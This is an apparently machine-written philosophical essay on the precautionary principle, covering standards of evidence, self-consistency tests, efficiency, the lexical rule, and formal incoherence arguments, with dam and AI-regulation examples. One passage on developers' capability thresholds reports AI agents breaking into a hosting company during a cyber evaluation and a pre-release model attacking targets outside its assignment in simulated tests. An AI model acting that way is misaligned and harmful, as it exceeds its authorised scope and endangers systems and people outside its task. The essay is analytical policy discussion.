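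### One AI target and three standards of evidence

Suppose a government adopts the target that no AI model should enable a cyberattack that kills 1,000 or more people, for example by disabling hospitals. A developer wants to release a new model that is very good at programming. The government's response depends on the knowledge condition.

| Knowledge condition | What satisfies it | Which models it covers | What it would trigger |
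|---|---|---|---|
| A conceivable route to catastrophe | A story that leads from the model to the deaths, with no evidence for the steps | Practically all, including weak ones | A halt to every release, and also an objection to the halt, since someone can imagine deaths that a delayed model would have prevented |
| A scientifically plausible mechanism | Some support for every step: similar models find flaws in software, hospitals run software with such flaws, and long outages delay urgent treatment | Most models with strong programming skills, even before testing | Tests before release, protection against theft, and access to the riskiest functions for vetted users only |
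| Measured capability or precedent | Tests in which this model breaks into well-defended systems, or a real attack involving a similar model | Only models with alarming test results or a relevant incident | Limits on the riskiest functions after the result or incident, and nothing before it |

A conceivable route to harm is too weak a standard of evidence because any response to it could also conceivably lead to harm. The philosopher Martin Peterson has proposed a rule close to this standard. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it rules out any act with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed level. Applied literally to this target, the rule might exclude both releasing the model and withholding it.

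The precautionary principle is probably workable if the standard of evidence is a plausible mechanism. The government then needs at least one precaution that has no plausible mechanism for causing 1,000 deaths itself. Limiting access to vetted users may qualify, because the people who defend hospital networks could be vetted and keep their access. If it does, then under Steel's procedure the government should not wait for measured capability before acting.

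The weakness of this standard is that a chain of plausible steps can be very improbable as a whole. If an attack needs five independent steps and each has a 20% chance of success, the attack has about a 0.03% chance of succeeding. Officials who check each step separately could easily overestimate the danger. Randall's requirement of a non-trivial chance corrects for this if officials treat 0.03% as a rough guess. They would also have to decide whether such a chance is trivial when 1,000 lives are at stake.

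Measured capability and precedent are both stronger evidence than a mechanism, but a test shows what a model can do under particular conditions, while a precedent shows what has happened. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI cyber evaluation. METR, which measures AI capabilities, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). The attack is a precedent for AI agents breaking into a real company, but not for an attack that kills people. A government that required a precedent would have to decide in advance how similar the earlier case must be.

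### The thresholds that developers use

AI developers already apply something like the precautionary principle to their own models. Their policies set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. The threshold serves as the harm condition, although it describes what a model could help someone do rather than the damage itself. The knowledge condition is the test results a developer requires before it treats a model as having reached the threshold, and the safeguards are the precaution.

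OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes High and Critical levels for cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as High at launch, as a precaution. The company took a similar approach to the Critical level in August. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

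"Cannot rule out" resembles one of Manson's example knowledge conditions, under which a threat counts unless someone has disproved it beyond reasonable doubt. Taken literally, this standard is close to mere conceivability, because no finite set of tests can prove that a model lacks an ability. In practice, OpenAI probably had some positive evidence about Astra, which would place its standard between a plausible mechanism and measured capability.

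OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level on 1 September, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026). This implies a more demanding standard than the August statement, because OpenAI now asserted that the model had reached the threshold. It began releasing Astra two days later. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities. *GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

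The weaker finding led to a halt in some work, while the stronger one accompanied a release. Randall's scheme can make sense of this seemingly backwards result. A short restriction needs little evidence to justify it if the developer tests the model in the meantime, because the tests are likely to produce more evidence. The release is harder to justify this way because it depends on whether the safeguards keep the dangerous capabilities out of reach.

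Later tests of Astra exposed a gap in thresholds of this kind, which cover what a model can do when asked but not what it does unasked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version in simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026). OpenAI has since dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

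On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons of these kinds. The threshold's harm condition explains much of this result, because a model can give a capable group serious help without helping it create a novel weapon.

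The standard of evidence may also have mattered. Anthropic may require measured capability, counting the threshold as crossed only when its evaluators find that the model has the relevant ability. Under OpenAI's August standard, the same test results might have triggered the stronger safeguards unless the evaluators were confident that Mythos 5 could not help with a novel weapon.

Munthe's objection applies to both companies. Each chose its own thresholds and decided how much evidence was enough, so each also decided how much to give up for precaution on behalf of people outside the company who would bear the risk. A government that wrote these thresholds into law could keep the tests and safeguards, but it would have to justify the thresholds to the public.

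## Checking that the rule does not condemn its own precaution

After an authority has chosen a safety target and a standard of evidence, it still has to check its own precautionary measure against them. Most such measures carry some risk, so a version of the precautionary principle strict enough to stop a dangerous activity may also rule out the measure taken against it.

### Sunstein's charge of paralysis

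Sunstein (2003) gives the best-known statement of this problem in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He accepts weak precaution but objects to a strong form that covers every risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the costs. He has some sympathy with critics who find strong precaution too expensive, but he thinks its worse fault is that it "leads in no direction at all", because it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.

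Regulation can cause harm by taking away a benefit. A drug agency that demands long trials may delay medicines that would have saved lives. Regulation can also replace one danger with another. In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products, although many of the likely substitutes cause cancer too. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal, which warms the climate.

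Sunstein uses arsenic in drinking water to show how the contradiction arises. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency was deciding whether to lower the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. Each year the stricter limit would cost more than $200 million and save between five and just over a hundred lives. The agency's head feared that the expense would force some water companies to close, and that their customers would dig private wells in areas where arsenic occurs naturally at 700 parts per billion or more. A strong precautionary principle would therefore require the stricter limit because of the risk from tap water, but also forbid it because of the risk from wells.

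Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, so they worry more about a new drug's side effects than about the patients it would have saved. They also tend to assume that nature is benign, and vivid dangers come to mind more easily than dull ones. This diagnosis counts against Sandin's advice to consider only the danger that is salient in the context. Steel agrees that the advice seems to strengthen the critics' case.

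Other defenders rely on the common view that a duty not to cause harm is stronger than a duty to do good. If so, a government might be right to give less weight to the benefits that a regulation takes away. Steel replies that regulating is itself an act, so a government whose regulation causes harm has breached the stronger duty, whereas a government that fails to protect people from a company's chemical has breached only the weaker one. The distinction would therefore tend to favour leaving the chemical on the market.

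A different reply, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Sunstein attacks a straw man. On this reply, he assumes that any risk can trigger the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal, but most versions apply only to severe threats, and in the historical cases of late regulation the risks were far from equal. Confining the principle to severe threats does remove many conflicts, probably including the one over arsenic, but not the one between nuclear accidents and global warming, because both could be catastrophic. A large difference between the risks also doesn't resolve the conflict under a version that ignores their size, such as one that any plausible mechanism is enough to trigger.

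Peterson makes a more formal charge of incoherence, claiming to prove that every serious formulation of the principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Randall objects that the proof assumes people can list every outcome, rank them all and estimate their relative likelihood. Those are ideal conditions for ordinary risk management, and the principle is meant for cases where they do not hold. This only partly answers Peterson, since one would hope that a good rule stays coherent when the information improves.

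### Steel's test and the carbon tax

Steel accepts that regulations have risks of their own and proposes checking for them before adopting a measure. In his self-consistency test, officials treat the precaution as a new activity and ask whether its side effects meet the same harm and knowledge conditions that they applied to the original activity. If the side effects meet both, the precaution fails the test.

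Steel illustrates the test with climate change. The version of the precautionary principle he favours calls for phasing out or significantly restricting any activity with a plausible mechanism for causing a catastrophe. Unlimited burning of fossil fuels is such an activity, because scientists understand how it warms the planet and the warming could severely harm many millions of people. One way to restrict this burning is a carbon tax, which charges emitters for each tonne of carbon dioxide they release.

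Officials then apply the same version of the principle to the tax. The tax is estimated to reduce world output by 1% to 3.5% by 2050. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2.5% a year, it would reach the size it would have had in 2050 about five to seventeen months late. Steel does not count this as a catastrophe, so the version that recommends the tax does not also recommend against it.

The tax passes unless its harms are bad enough, and well enough supported by evidence, to trigger the same version of the principle. It does not have to be harmless, and nobody has to show that its benefits exceed its costs. Some climate measures would fail this test. If every government banned fossil fuels next month, farmers would lose the fuel for their tractors and much of their fertiliser, and famine would be a plausible result.

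The lack of a common measure for health and economic catastrophes can change the result of the test. The tax might cross the threshold for an economic catastrophe if officials set that threshold at a 3% loss, but it would easily pass the test if they set it at 10%. The example does not show how to choose between these thresholds.

Steel could reply that the test requires no exchange rate between health and money, because officials only have to ask whether each harm crosses its own threshold. The difficulty then lies in choosing thresholds that represent harms of similar gravity. A better reply is to measure both harms by the number of people severely harmed. This makes sense for the tax because lost income can damage health, and Sunstein notes that large expenditures are associated with worse health.

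Steel's conclusion is reasonable for a well-designed tax, but the worldwide estimate of 1% to 3.5% is not enough to establish it. If a country that produces 1% of world output lost everything it produces, world output would fall by only 1%. Officials would also need to know who would pay the tax and how governments would spend the revenue. A tax that compensated the poorest households would probably pass the consistency check, but one that made cooking fuel unaffordable for hundreds of millions of people might not.

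### Versions that ban everything

Steel also claims that self-consistency would "eliminate versions of PP that ban everything". The obvious example is a version triggered by any conceivable harm, which bans every activity and every ban.

Munthe thinks Steel is wrong that his self-consistency test can show a version of the precautionary principle to be mistaken. The test checks a measure against a version, whether or not anyone has good reason to accept that version. If every measure fails, the version cannot justify any of them, but it may still be correct. Munthe calls such a version "practically inert" and compares it to a rule against needlessly torturing unicorns, which may be valid although nobody ever has an opportunity to apply it.

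Munthe uses a separate requirement to reject the version itself, namely that a plausible precautionary principle must not systematically ban all options. Steel treats this requirement as a misunderstanding of consistency. Munthe answers that the requirement was never about consistency, although it also prevents the paradox, and that an authority could adopt both requirements.

Munthe is right about the test taken alone. But an authority following Steel's procedure for choosing a knowledge condition looks for a version that at least one precaution can satisfy, so it would never select a version that bans everything. The disagreement makes little practical difference to officials who follow the whole procedure.

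It matters more to anyone who wants to know what governments are obliged to do. The comparison with unicorns is misleading here, because everybody constantly breaks a rule that bans every option, including doing nothing, whereas nobody can break a rule about unicorns. If the rule that bans every option remained valid, every government would act wrongly whatever it did. This is a good reason to add Munthe's requirement.

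His requirement also has a gap. It rejects only versions that systematically ban all options, so a version that works well for most threats can meet the requirement and still ban every option in a particular case.

### A restriction with its own route to catastrophe

Suppose that an old dam stands above a city, and that a catastrophe is any event that kills more than 10,000 people. The figures here are invented and cover the next 20 years. With the reservoir full, there is a 5% chance that the dam bursts and floods the city. Keeping the reservoir half empty reduces this to 0.5%. But the city and the farms that feed it depend on the stored water, and with only half of it there is a 0.4% chance that a long drought causes a catastrophe. The total risk therefore falls from 5% to about 0.9%. A halt to AI training could likewise make one catastrophe less likely and another more likely.

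Most people would lower the water, but officials can't justify doing so under the version that Steel favours. Engineers can describe a plausible mechanism by which a full reservoir leads to catastrophe, so the version recommends restricting how much water the city stores. But hydrologists can describe one for a half-empty reservoir, so the version also recommends against the restriction. The restriction fails because it creates a new drought risk, and it would fail even if that risk were 0.004%, since the version requires only a plausible mechanism. The remaining 0.5% chance of a flood doesn't count against the restriction, because it comes from the water still in the reservoir.

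Boyer-Kassem reports that Steel refuses to adopt any fixed standard of evidence, so officials may try a stricter one. Suppose engineers have measured water seeping through the dam, but the drought warning comes from a single computer simulation. If officials require field measurements, only the flood risk still counts, so the restriction passes.

This works only because the evidence about drought is weaker. Suppose instead that a dam of the same design has burst elsewhere, and that layers of mud in a nearby lake record one sufficiently severe drought in the past 5,000 years. Both dangers now have a precedent, and if the evidence for them is equally good, any standard of evidence either includes both or excludes both. No standard allows the principle to recommend lowering the water, so Steel's objection to fixed thresholds of evidence also applies to his own adjustable one.

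If the evidence about drought is stronger, the result can be worse than having no recommendation. Suppose the lake mud provides a precedent for the drought, but no dam of this design has ever burst and the 5% figure is the engineers' rough estimate. If officials require a precedent, only the drought counts. The principle then recommends against storing too little water, and filling the reservoir passes the test. Officials would be accepting a 5% risk of catastrophe to avoid a 0.4% risk. They could prevent this by considering only measures against the flood, but they would then be disregarding a serious danger because another was more salient, which is Steel's objection to Sandin.

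When the principle makes no recommendation, the reservoir normally stays full. This strains the meta-rule, although Steel could answer that uncertainty is not what stops the officials. Even if they knew both probabilities exactly, this version of the principle would still recommend against both options, because it ignores how large the risks are. That is correct, but uncertainty can still play a part. If the officials could show that the drought would never happen, they could lower the water at once, so their inability to rule it out helps keep the city below a full reservoir. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel's meta-rule also forbids letting uncertainty make a version inapplicable, which is close to what has happened here.

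### Ways out

The officials can change the rule, or they can keep it and look for a better measure. The table compares their options, again with invented figures.

| Option | Risk of flood | Risk from drought | Total risk | Does the measure pass under the version that any plausible mechanism triggers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reservoir | 5% | 0% | 5% | No measure has been taken |
| Half-empty reservoir | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | No |
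| Reservoir lowered by a tenth during an inspection | 4% | 0% | 4% | Yes |
| Half-empty reservoir, with new wells for part of the city | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.6% | No |
| Half-empty reservoir, with a pipe that can supply the city and its farms | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% | Yes |

Changing the rule would mean comparing total risks. The encyclopedia takes from Randall the suitable requirement that a precaution should not raise the overall level of threat. Officials who followed it would lower the water, because that would cut the total risk from 5% to 0.9%. They would not need exact probabilities. Lowering the water reduces the flood risk by 4.5 percentage points, so the total falls as long as the new drought risk is below 4.5%, about eleven times the estimate. If lowering the water removes nine-tenths of the flood risk whatever its size, the total also falls as long as the original flood risk was above about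 0.44%, a little under a tenth of the estimate.

Comparing totals also brings back the problem of a common measure. If the drought would kill 20 times as many people as the flood, lowering the water reduces the chance of a catastrophe but increases expected deaths. Totals also don't show who is at risk, which may differ, since a flood would kill people who live below the dam and a drought might mainly kill poor families who could not afford imported food.

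A larger difficulty is that comparing totals replaces the version with another rule. Officials would ask whether a measure makes catastrophe less likely overall, instead of whether it has a plausible route to catastrophe. Steel has since moved in this direction. *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023), which he wrote with the philosopher Paul Bartha, is about how to divide resources among several possible catastrophes. It uses a lexical rule, under which avoiding catastrophe comes before all other costs and benefits. In a case like the dam, some comparison of this kind seems unavoidable when no better measure exists, because a principle that cannot distinguish 5% from 0.9% does not protect the city.

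Officials who keep the original version can act in steps. They might first lower the water by a tenth, which leaves enough for the worst drought that hydrologists consider plausible, and inspect the part of the dam this exposes. The inspection would produce evidence, as Randall recommends, and might break the tie between the two dangers. But this step reduces the total risk only to 4%, and it passes the test while half-emptying the reservoir, which would reduce the total risk to 0.9%, fails. The step is also too small to be the significant restriction that the version requires, so the officials can't stop there.

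Splitting a measure into steps can also hide that the whole measure would fail the test. If officials lower the water by a tenth each year and examine each step separately, every step may look harmless, yet after five years the reservoir is half empty. Steel points out that many decision rules give different answers depending on whether people frame a decision narrowly or broadly, so this weakness is not unique to precaution. The officials can address it by testing the whole plan as well as each step.

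They can also add safeguards against the drought. New wells for part of the city would reduce the drought risk to 0.1%, but the measure would still fail because a plausible mechanism for drought would remain. A pipe from another river that could supply the whole city and its farms would remove the mechanism, so the combined measure would pass. Safeguards could also work in some of Sunstein's cases. A government that tightened the arsenic limit could pay for treatment at small water companies, so that customers had no reason to dig wells. A government that banned asbestos could require manufacturers to use substitutes that do not cause cancer.

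Each safeguard needs the same test, because a pipe can break and a subsidy can take money from hospitals. Officials can stop testing once no remaining side effect meets both the harm condition and the knowledge condition. But the pipe might cost far more than lowering the water, and self-consistency doesn't limit how much the city should spend to make its measure pass.

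## Choosing the least costly measure that is adequate

Efficiency, the other half of Steel's proportionality, partly limits what the city below the weak dam should spend. Officials list the available measures, discard any that would miss the safety target or fail the self-consistency test, and choose the cheapest of the rest.

Suppose the city's target is a risk of catastrophe of at most 0.5% over 20 years. Lowering the reservoir by a tenth costs €10 million but leaves a 4% risk, so it misses the target. Half-emptying the reservoir and building the pipe costs €900 million and leaves a 0.5% risk, which meets it. Engineers then propose rebuilding the weak section of the dam for €600 million, which would cut the risk to 0.3% and keep all of the water. The city should rebuild, because that is the cheapest measure that meets the target. If rebuilding cost €1 billion, the city should half-empty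 the reservoir and build the pipe instead. Rebuilding would still be safer, but both measures would meet the target and the pipe option would cost less.

Costs here include more than money. A pipe that drained a wetland could pass the self-consistency test, because losing a wetland is not a catastrophe under the city's definition. Officials would still count the loss when they compared the pipe with other measures, and they might have to decide how many euros the wetland is worth. Often they can avoid this because one measure is less costly in every respect, as rebuilding would be if it took less money than the pipe and spared the wetland.

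### Efficiency and cost-benefit analysis

Applying efficiency is different from doing a cost-benefit analysis. In a cost-benefit analysis of the dam, officials would put a money value on a flooded city, multiply it by the reduction in risk, and compare the result with the €600 million. Under efficiency, they compare the €600 million only with the price of other measures that meet the target. Economists call this cost-effectiveness analysis, and it doesn't require a price for a human life.

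Choosing the least costly adequate measure requires judging whether each measure meets the target. Under the meta-rule, officials have to accept a reasonable judgement on this and cannot insist on proof.

The two methods can also give different answers. If a €1 million repair would leave a risk of 0.51%, the city would have to reject it under efficiency and spend €600 million instead. If an extra €1 million spent on rebuilding would cut the remaining risk from 0.3% to 0.01%, the city would have no reason under efficiency to spend it. A cost-benefit analyst who put a high value on the city would approve the extra million and at least consider the cheap repair. In these two cases, following the analyst's advice seems more sensible than following Steel's method.

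The critic's better point is that efficiency moves the comparison of costs and benefits to an earlier stage. If a city chooses a target of 0.5% knowing that the cheapest way to meet it costs €600 million, it has decided that the extra safety is worth at least that much, which is Munthe's "price of precaution" again. Elected officials still have to make that decision, though there is some value in their making it openly instead of leaving it to an analyst's assumptions.

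### The lexical rule

The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed a rule in 2021 that does not need a target, and Steel and Bartha used it in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*. Officials following this lexical rule first make the probability of catastrophe as low as possible, and consider other costs and benefits only to break ties. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out its simplest form, which scores every outcome twice. The score *u*₁ is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The score *u*₂ measures ordinary costs and benefits. If *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the possible states of the world, and *p*(*s*ᵢ | A) is the probability of state *s*ᵢ when officials take action A, then the expected scores of A are:

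EU₁(A) = Σ *p*(*s*ᵢ | A) × *u*₁(A, *s*ᵢ)

EU₂(A) = Σ *p*(*s*ᵢ | A) × *u*₂(A, *s*ᵢ)

Under the lexical rule, officials should choose B over A if EU₁(B) is greater than EU₁(A), or if the two are equal and EU₂(B) is greater than EU₂(A). Because *u*₁ is always −1 or 0, EU₁ is minus the probability of catastrophe. In the dam example, EU₁ is −0.05 for a full reservoir and −0.009 for a half-empty one, so if these are the only options, the city should half-empty the reservoir. The lexical rule is an improvement in this case because the version of the precautionary principle triggered by any plausible mechanism could not justify either option.

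The rule also keeps all of standard decision theory except the axiom of continuity. *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?* (Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne, 2023) states the axiom as follows: if someone prefers C to B and B to A, there must be some probability λ at which they are indifferent between having B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability λ and A otherwise. Let A be a catastrophe, B an ordinary year, and C the same year with an extra €100. Under the lexical rule, the gamble is worse than B whenever λ is below 1, because it brings some chance of catastrophe. When λ is 1, the gamble is the same as C, which is better than B, so the two are not equally good at any λ.

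Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that no benefit could outweigh a chance of catastrophe, however small. Bartha and DesRoches offer a practical defence that does not require this belief. In an urgent decision, officials may be unable to estimate probabilities and values well enough to calculate an expected cost, but may still be able to tell which option makes catastrophe least likely. A simple rule based on that ranking could then produce better decisions than a precise calculation with unreliable numbers.

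Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne let the people making the decision define what counts as a catastrophe, and they add further levels of score for ranking different kinds of catastrophe. One person may regard locking up an unconvicted suspect as a catastrophe that nothing can justify, while another would accept it to prevent a terrorist attack. The extra levels let the rule represent both views, but it will give different recommendations to officials who disagree about the ranking.

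### Three rules and three options

Suppose a government worries that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe and has three options. The figures are invented, and each option's risks include any that it creates.

| Option | Probability of catastrophe | EU₁ | Cost | Meets a target of 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 5% | −0.05 | 0 | No |
| Licensing | 1% | −0.01 | 1 | Yes |
| Pause | 0.9% | −0.009 | 10 | Yes |

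If licensing and the pause both pass the self-consistency test, the government should choose licensing under efficiency, because both meet the target and licensing costs less. Under the lexical rule it should choose the pause, because −0.009 is greater than −0.01. That would hold even if the pause cost 10 million instead of 10.

A government that minimises expected cost also needs a figure for the cost of the catastrophe, *K*, in the same units. The expected cost is 0.05*K* with no restriction, 0.01*K* + 1 with licensing, and 0.009*K* + 10 with the pause. Licensing is better than no restriction if *K* is above 25, and the pause is better than licensing if *K* is above 9,000.

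If one unit is €1 billion and the government values each life at €5 million, a *K* of 25 corresponds to 5,000 deaths and a *K* of 9,000 to 1.8 million. If it counts only deaths, the government should therefore do nothing about a catastrophe that would kill 1,000 people, license developers if it would kill 100,000, and pause development if it would kill everyone. Under the lexical rule, it would pause development in all three cases, if it counted 1,000 deaths as a catastrophe.

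Each rule depends heavily on a figure that nobody knows well. Expected cost depends on *K*. Efficiency depends on the target and on whether licensing meets it. If the true risk with licensing is 1.1%, efficiency requires the pause, which costs ten times as much. If the target is 0.5%, neither measure is adequate and efficiency can't choose between them. The lexical rule depends on the order of the risks. It is reliable when one option is clearly safer, as licensing is compared with no restriction. But the estimated risks of licensing and a pause differ by only 0.1 percentage points, which is much smaller than the likely error in either estimate. If licensing actually left a risk of 0.8%, a government following the lexical rule would have paid more for a pause that was more dangerous.

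Ordinary costs will also rarely count under the lexical rule, because two options almost never have exactly the same probability of catastrophe. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* describes precaution as a "continuous variable", and many measures come in degrees. If every extra month of a pause lowered the risk slightly, a government following the lexical rule would have to choose the longest pause available, however much people lost by it.

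One remedy is to treat small differences in risk as ties. If the government rounds both risks to 1%, it chooses licensing because licensing costs less. But rounding causes problems of its own, which are part of a long dispute about whether any precautionary decision rule can be coherent.

### Peterson's argument that precaution is incoherent

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, bases his charge of incoherence on two theorems about decisions that may have fatal outcomes. The more general theorem shows that four conditions cannot all hold together:

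- *Precaution*: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, the other act is better, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- *The Archimedean condition*: if a better non-fatal outcome becomes less likely and a worse one more likely, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
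- *Dominance*: an act is not worse than another if its outcome is at least as good in every state of the world.
- *Total order*: a decision-maker can rank all acts, and the ranking is transitive, so if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X is better than Z.

Peterson concludes that we must reject the precautionary condition because the other conditions are so reasonable. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, replies that we should reject the Archimedean condition instead. People who call an outcome catastrophic often mean that ordinary benefits cannot compensate for it. The Archimedean condition denies this, so they can reject that condition without contradicting themselves.

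Boyer-Kassem also argues that Peterson's precautionary condition is a poor summary of the principle, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. In his example, a nuclear plant is leaking and the security service can send in a repair team under plan X or plan Y. The team dies in one scenario under Y and in several under X, each less likely than the one under Y. Suppose Y's fatal scenario has a probability of 10%, and X has six fatal scenarios with a probability of 5% each. The team's risk of death is then 10% under Y and 30% under X. But Peterson's condition compares 10% with 5% and favours X, which no sensible advocate of precaution would choose.

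Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, thinks this example is easy to repair. Since the same thing happens in all six scenarios, decision theorists would normally treat them as a single scenario with a probability of 30%, and the condition then favours Y. Boyer-Kassem anticipated this, noting that the six scenarios could lead to slightly different disasters, making it unclear which ones to merge. Stefánsson's more convincing reply is to apply the condition only where each act has one possible fatal outcome. A general principle has to work in simple cases too, so a contradiction there would still be a problem for it.

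The Archimedean condition is therefore the main point of disagreement. Peterson accepted in his reply that the intuition behind it conflicts with precaution. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, concludes that the theorem shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis. Someone who accepts precaution contradicts only a condition they never accepted. The choice between precaution and cost-benefit analysis depends on how people value different outcomes.

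Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could extend the theorem to outcomes that people cannot rank against each other, such as a lost life and a lost income. Rush Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) does so. Stewart drops dominance and total order, and allows for likelihoods that nobody can compare. His two main conditions apply to pairs of acts that have the same possible outcomes, one of them catastrophic, where one act is sufficiently more likely to cause the catastrophe. The precautionary condition requires that the riskier act never be acceptable in a choice between the two. The Archimedean condition requires only that the riskier act be acceptable in at least one such pair.

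This result is mathematically much stronger than Peterson's because it assumes so little. But one of Stewart's two conditions is now close to a denial of the other, which supports Boyer-Kassem's reading that the dispute is about values. The result also makes the consequence of his position clearer. Anyone who avoids the contradiction by rejecting Stewart's Archimedean condition must refuse every trade of this kind, however small the extra danger and however large the benefit, once the difference in likelihood counts as sufficient.

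Stewart also explores applying both kinds of reasoning in turn. Officials would first calculate expected utility, using ranges of reasonable probabilities and values instead of single figures. They would keep every option that is best on at least one reasonable assessment, then use a more cautious rule to choose among those. In the three-option example, suppose reasonable people put the harm from the catastrophe between 1,000 and 20,000. Licensing is best at the lower end and the pause at the upper end, so both remain, and officials would choose the pause under the cautious rule. If the range were 1,000 to 8,000, only licensing would remain. This method reverses the order of the lexical rule and avoids its most extreme results, because a tiny reduction in risk cannot justify an option that is too expensive on every reasonable assessment.

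### Trading small risks for ordinary benefits

Most defenders of precaution accept some added danger in exchange for benefits. Stefánsson's 2018 paper gives the example of AI research, which most people support because it promises fewer traffic deaths and more accurate medical diagnoses, even though many scholars have warned that it could lead to catastrophe. Steel objected to Peterson's version of the Archimedean condition because people with only rough categories, such as "some evidence" and "strong evidence", could not say what increase in danger would *exactly* offset a benefit. Stefánsson therefore requires only that a benefit can *at least* offset some non-negligible increase in danger, and he shows that this weaker condition still creates a problem for precautionary principles.

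One way to allow trades is to ignore small differences in risk, as a government does when it rounds 0.9% up to 1%. Suppose it ignores any difference below half a percentage point and chooses by cost instead. It is comparing three licences, again with invented figures. The strict one leaves a 1% risk and costs 1, the moderate one leaves 1.3% and costs 0.7, and the loose one leaves 1.6% and costs 0.4. The government prefers the moderate licence to the strict one because it costs less and the difference in risk is only 0.3 points. It prefers the loose licence to the moderate one for the same reason. But it prefers the strict licence to the loose one, because a difference of 0.6 points is too large to ignore. These preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity. Stefánsson proves that this can happen under any rule that combines precaution with ignoring small differences, given his weakened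 condition and a technical assumption that large increases in risk are possible.

Defenders can instead ignore any risk below a fixed threshold. Efficiency works this way when the safety target is a probability, since every option within the target is adequate and the least costly one is chosen. This does not produce a circle, but Stefánsson shows that it conflicts with a different condition, which he calls Sub-alternative Dominance. This condition says that if one alternative is at least as good as another in every separate part, it should be at least as good as a whole, unless the parts affect one another.

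Suppose, for example, that an authority approves farm chemicals one at a time, with a target of at most a 1% chance of an environmental catastrophe. Twenty chemicals each carry an independent risk of 0.1%, and the authority approves them all because each is useful and well within the target. Together they carry a risk of about 2%, even if they don't interact, so the authority would have rejected the set if it had considered them all at once. To be sure of avoiding this, Stefánsson points out, the authority would have to make a single decision about every chemical it will ever be asked to approve, which is impossible.

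A partial solution is to set the target for all farm chemicals together and treat it as a budget. Each approval takes up part of the 1%, and once the budget is used up, the authority can approve a new chemical only by withdrawing an old one. The authority doesn't have to foresee every application, but it needs an estimate of each chemical's risk. Early applicants also gain an advantage over later ones, which may have better products. The budget has to cover everything that could cause the same catastrophe, including chemicals that other authorities regulate.

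### Stefánsson's trilemma

The lexical rule ignores neither small risks nor small differences, so Stefánsson's 2018 results do not apply to it directly. In his 2024 paper, he argues that the rule has at least one of three bad consequences: tiny differences matter enormously, choices form a cycle, or no choice is permissible in some situations.

Stefánsson's main example is a government deciding early in the Covid-19 pandemic whether to lock down. The government counts 10,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. All its health experts agree that without a lockdown there will be at most 9,999, and it decides that the economic gain from staying open is worth this. Then a maverick whom nobody trusts much, but who might be right, predicts 10,000. Under the lexical rule, no economic gain could now justify staying open, although the worst predicted outcome has risen by only one patient.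 Stefánsson considers the reply that 9,999 might be the number the hospitals can treat, so that one more patient would force doctors to choose whom to save. He answers that this would be tragic, but that only one person would go without care.

The government could avoid this by making the threshold vague, so that one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. It could then compare a series of policies, each of which adds one patient and enough money to compensate. Each policy is better than the one before, but the last leads to a clearly catastrophic number of patients, so the first is better than the last and the ranking is again circular. The government could break the circle by saying that somewhere in the middle it is indeterminate which of two neighbouring policies is better. If it may then choose either, the circle is still possible, and if it may choose neither,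 it is paralysed.

Stefánsson concedes that some thresholds may be truly binary. Human extinction may differ in kind from near-extinction, and he also mentions climatic tipping points and ecosystem collapse as candidates. In these cases, the jump at the threshold would reflect a real difference in the world. But he notes that if extinction is bad because of how many people never get to live, its badness is a matter of degree.

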